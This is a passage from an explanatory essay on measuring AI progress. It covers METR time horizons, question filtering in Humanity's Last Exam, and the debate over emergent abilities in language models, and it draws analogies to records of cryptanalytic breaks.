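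The data also include few tasks of some lengths. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, where the best models of 2025 were. Their topics are public, so a company could train for them, perhaps without meaning to. A commenter replied that six years of steady growth and similar trends in other data are much harder to explain away than any single value. METR has since increased its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31.

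The original tasks were all in software and research. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other areas, such as driving and operating a computer. A METR note on the measure's limits (2026) reports that horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but horizons for computer tasks that rely on vision are 40 to 100 times shorter. So the trend is a good record of one broad kind of work, much as the factoring record covers only factoring.

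### Tests that start at zero

Some test designers keep a question only if existing models get it wrong. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 2,500 expert-written questions, was filtered this way. The organisers tried each proposed question on several leading models and sent it to human reviewers only if the models failed. On multiple-choice questions, failing meant doing no better on average than guessing.

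Keeping only the questions that an existing model fails exaggerates later progress. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 questions, and its successor solves the same 60 and 15 more. On the full set, the score rises from 60% to 75%. On the 40 questions the first model failed, it rises from 0% to 37.5%. In general, if the old model solves a fraction s of the questions, the filter multiplies the successor's gain by 1/(1 − s). This factor is 2.5 in the example, but it would be 20 if the old model solved 95% of the questions.

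The filter can create the appearance of progress when models haven't improved. The first model will sometimes get some of the 40 questions right. If it has an even chance on ten of them, it will score about 12.5% when it takes the test again. An equally good model that solves a different set of 60 questions, including ten of the 40, scores 25% on its first attempt.

The same arithmetic applies to real schemes in NIST's competition. The 12 breaks after the first round raised the failure rate from 30% to 48% among all 69 submissions, but from 0% to 25% among the 48 that had survived that round. Most of the harder tier of CryptanalysisBench is filtered this way too, since almost all of its schemes have no known practical attack.

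Filtered tests are only partly comparable to schemes in use. Because of the deployment filter, a practical break must involve at least a minimum fall in security, whereas the score on a filtered test starts at zero and can rise one question at a time.

### Leaps in language models

In 2022 researchers reported that some abilities of language models, which they called "emergent", appear suddenly as the models get bigger. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* gives the example of three-digit addition. Small versions of GPT-3 failed at it, but the version with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) could do it.

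A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring causes many of these leaps. An answer to an addition problem usually counts only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all L digits right with probability p^L. The table shows what happens as p rises in equal steps:

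| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number wrong out of 5 | All 5 right | All 10 right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 4 | 0.03% | 0.00001% |
| 40% | 3 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 60% | 2 | 8% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 1 | 33% | 11% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The number of wrong digits falls steadily, while the share of perfect answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. Small tests exaggerate the jump, because a model that gives a perfect answer 1% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of scoring zero on 100 questions.

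The probabilities of meeting the 68 conditions in Wang's attack on SHA-1 multiply in the same way, but cryptanalysts count in bits, so removing one condition counts as one bit whether 68 remain or only five. Researchers use the same kind of scale when they record the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the right answer.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four sizes of GPT-3, with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When only perfect answers counted, the models' scores leapt on problems whose answers had four or five digits. The same answers improved smoothly when scored by how many digits needed changing. More test questions showed that even the smallest models did better than chance. The researchers also examined published claims from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. Two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice, accounted for more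 than 92% of the claimed leaps. That figure would be more informative alongside the share of all results that use those rules, which are among the most common ways to score a test. In a more direct check, the researchers used LaMDA, a Google model family, whose leaps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under a score that takes the model's confidence into account.

Researchers have also created leaps on purpose. Networks that compress and rebuild images improve smoothly with size, but if a rebuilt image counts as a success only when its error is below a cutoff, the ability seems to appear suddenly.

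Selection also affects measures of AI progress. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring rules and about ten model families, which makes nearly 90,000 possible curves. Some will look abrupt by chance, and people collect those. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed that some of the reported leaps were products of the analysis, but they didn't claim that real leaps are impossible.

### Leaps that remained

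Jason Wei, who had compiled a list of emergent abilities, defended them much as one might defend calling a cipher "broken". A user who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and Wei writes in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that giving partial credit for 37 seems unhelpful. He also complained that nobody had shown how to predict the jump from the smooth score. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist, similarly told Quanta Magazine that the abilities are still unpredictable without a way to tell which scores will jump and when.

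These replies don't dispute that the underlying improvement is smooth. A stronger reply is that some leaps remain when the score is changed. Wei shows that on a task of writing words in the phonetic alphabet, even the logarithmic score bends sharply. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists modular arithmetic and French–English translation among the tasks that still jump. It also criticises the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect leaps, which divides the total gain by the typical gain between neighbouring model sizes. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% give only 8.5, far below the threshold of 100, although the rise from 20% to 90% clearly looks like a leap.

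*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plots performance against training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, instead of model size. On two large multiple-choice tests, models do no better than guessing until their loss falls below a certain value, then improve. Two continuous scores show the same turning point. It is more a bend in the curve than a vertical step, but nobody could have predicted it by extending the flat part.

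The best later evidence comes from training the same model many times. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40. At each model size, it trained hundreds of copies that differed only in their random starting point. At many sizes the copies fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. The share of successful copies rose gradually with model size. But developers usually train a large model only once, and a chart with one copy per size jumps when an unsuccessful copy happens to be followed by a successful one.

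The two groups still appeared under a continuous measure of error, so all-or-nothing scoring didn't create them. There was also one real threshold, at three layers or a certain minimum width, where successful copies first appeared quite abruptly. Most copies succeeded only at a much larger size, so a chart of single copies would have put the threshold in the wrong place. In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues partly reset a small existing language model 80 times and retrained it, with multiple-choice questions as 10% of the data. Some copies learned to give valid answers and others scored near zero, while a model three times larger succeeded every time.

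Cryptanalysts also see the history of each scheme play out only once. Nobody can rerun the search for attacks on HAWK hundreds of times to find out how often the milder attack would have come first.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of language models' gains as contested. But the smooth curves reported by Schaeffer and colleagues and the two groups reported by Zhao and colleagues can both hold, because the curves concern how researchers score an answer, while the groups concern whether a particular model has learned a method at all.

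### Which records match

Some cryptanalytic records have a reasonable counterpart:

| Cryptanalysis | Counterpart | What they share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Famous breaks | AI Impacts' trends, lists of emergent abilities | people picked the cases because they looked abrupt |
| Long-running attack problems | Sherry and Thompson's families | the problem stays in the record after somebody finds a faster method |
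| Factoring records | METR's time horizons | the largest task that the best method can manage |
| Schemes that survived review | *Humanity's Last Exam* | cases got in only because known methods had failed |
| The label "broken" | exact-match scoring | partial progress counts for nothing |

Cryptanalysis has no counterpart to the Epoch index, because nobody tracks how much computation it takes to break a large group of schemes in a common unit. Setting the index's smooth line beside SIKE and MD5 compares an aggregate of 41 tests with two cases chosen for their sudden falls, so it doesn't show that cryptanalysis is the more erratic field. A fairer match for SIKE would be a single task that models had failed for years, with a continuous score and results from every model over that period.

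Sherry and Thompson's algorithm families are the best evidence that large steps are common even without an adversary, a deployment filter or a label. Their scoring hides small improvements, so the families can't show what share of all progress comes in large steps. They do show that a single new algorithm can remove 20 bits of work on a problem that protects no secrets. The first improvement to the largest-sum problem did this for a list of a million numbers.
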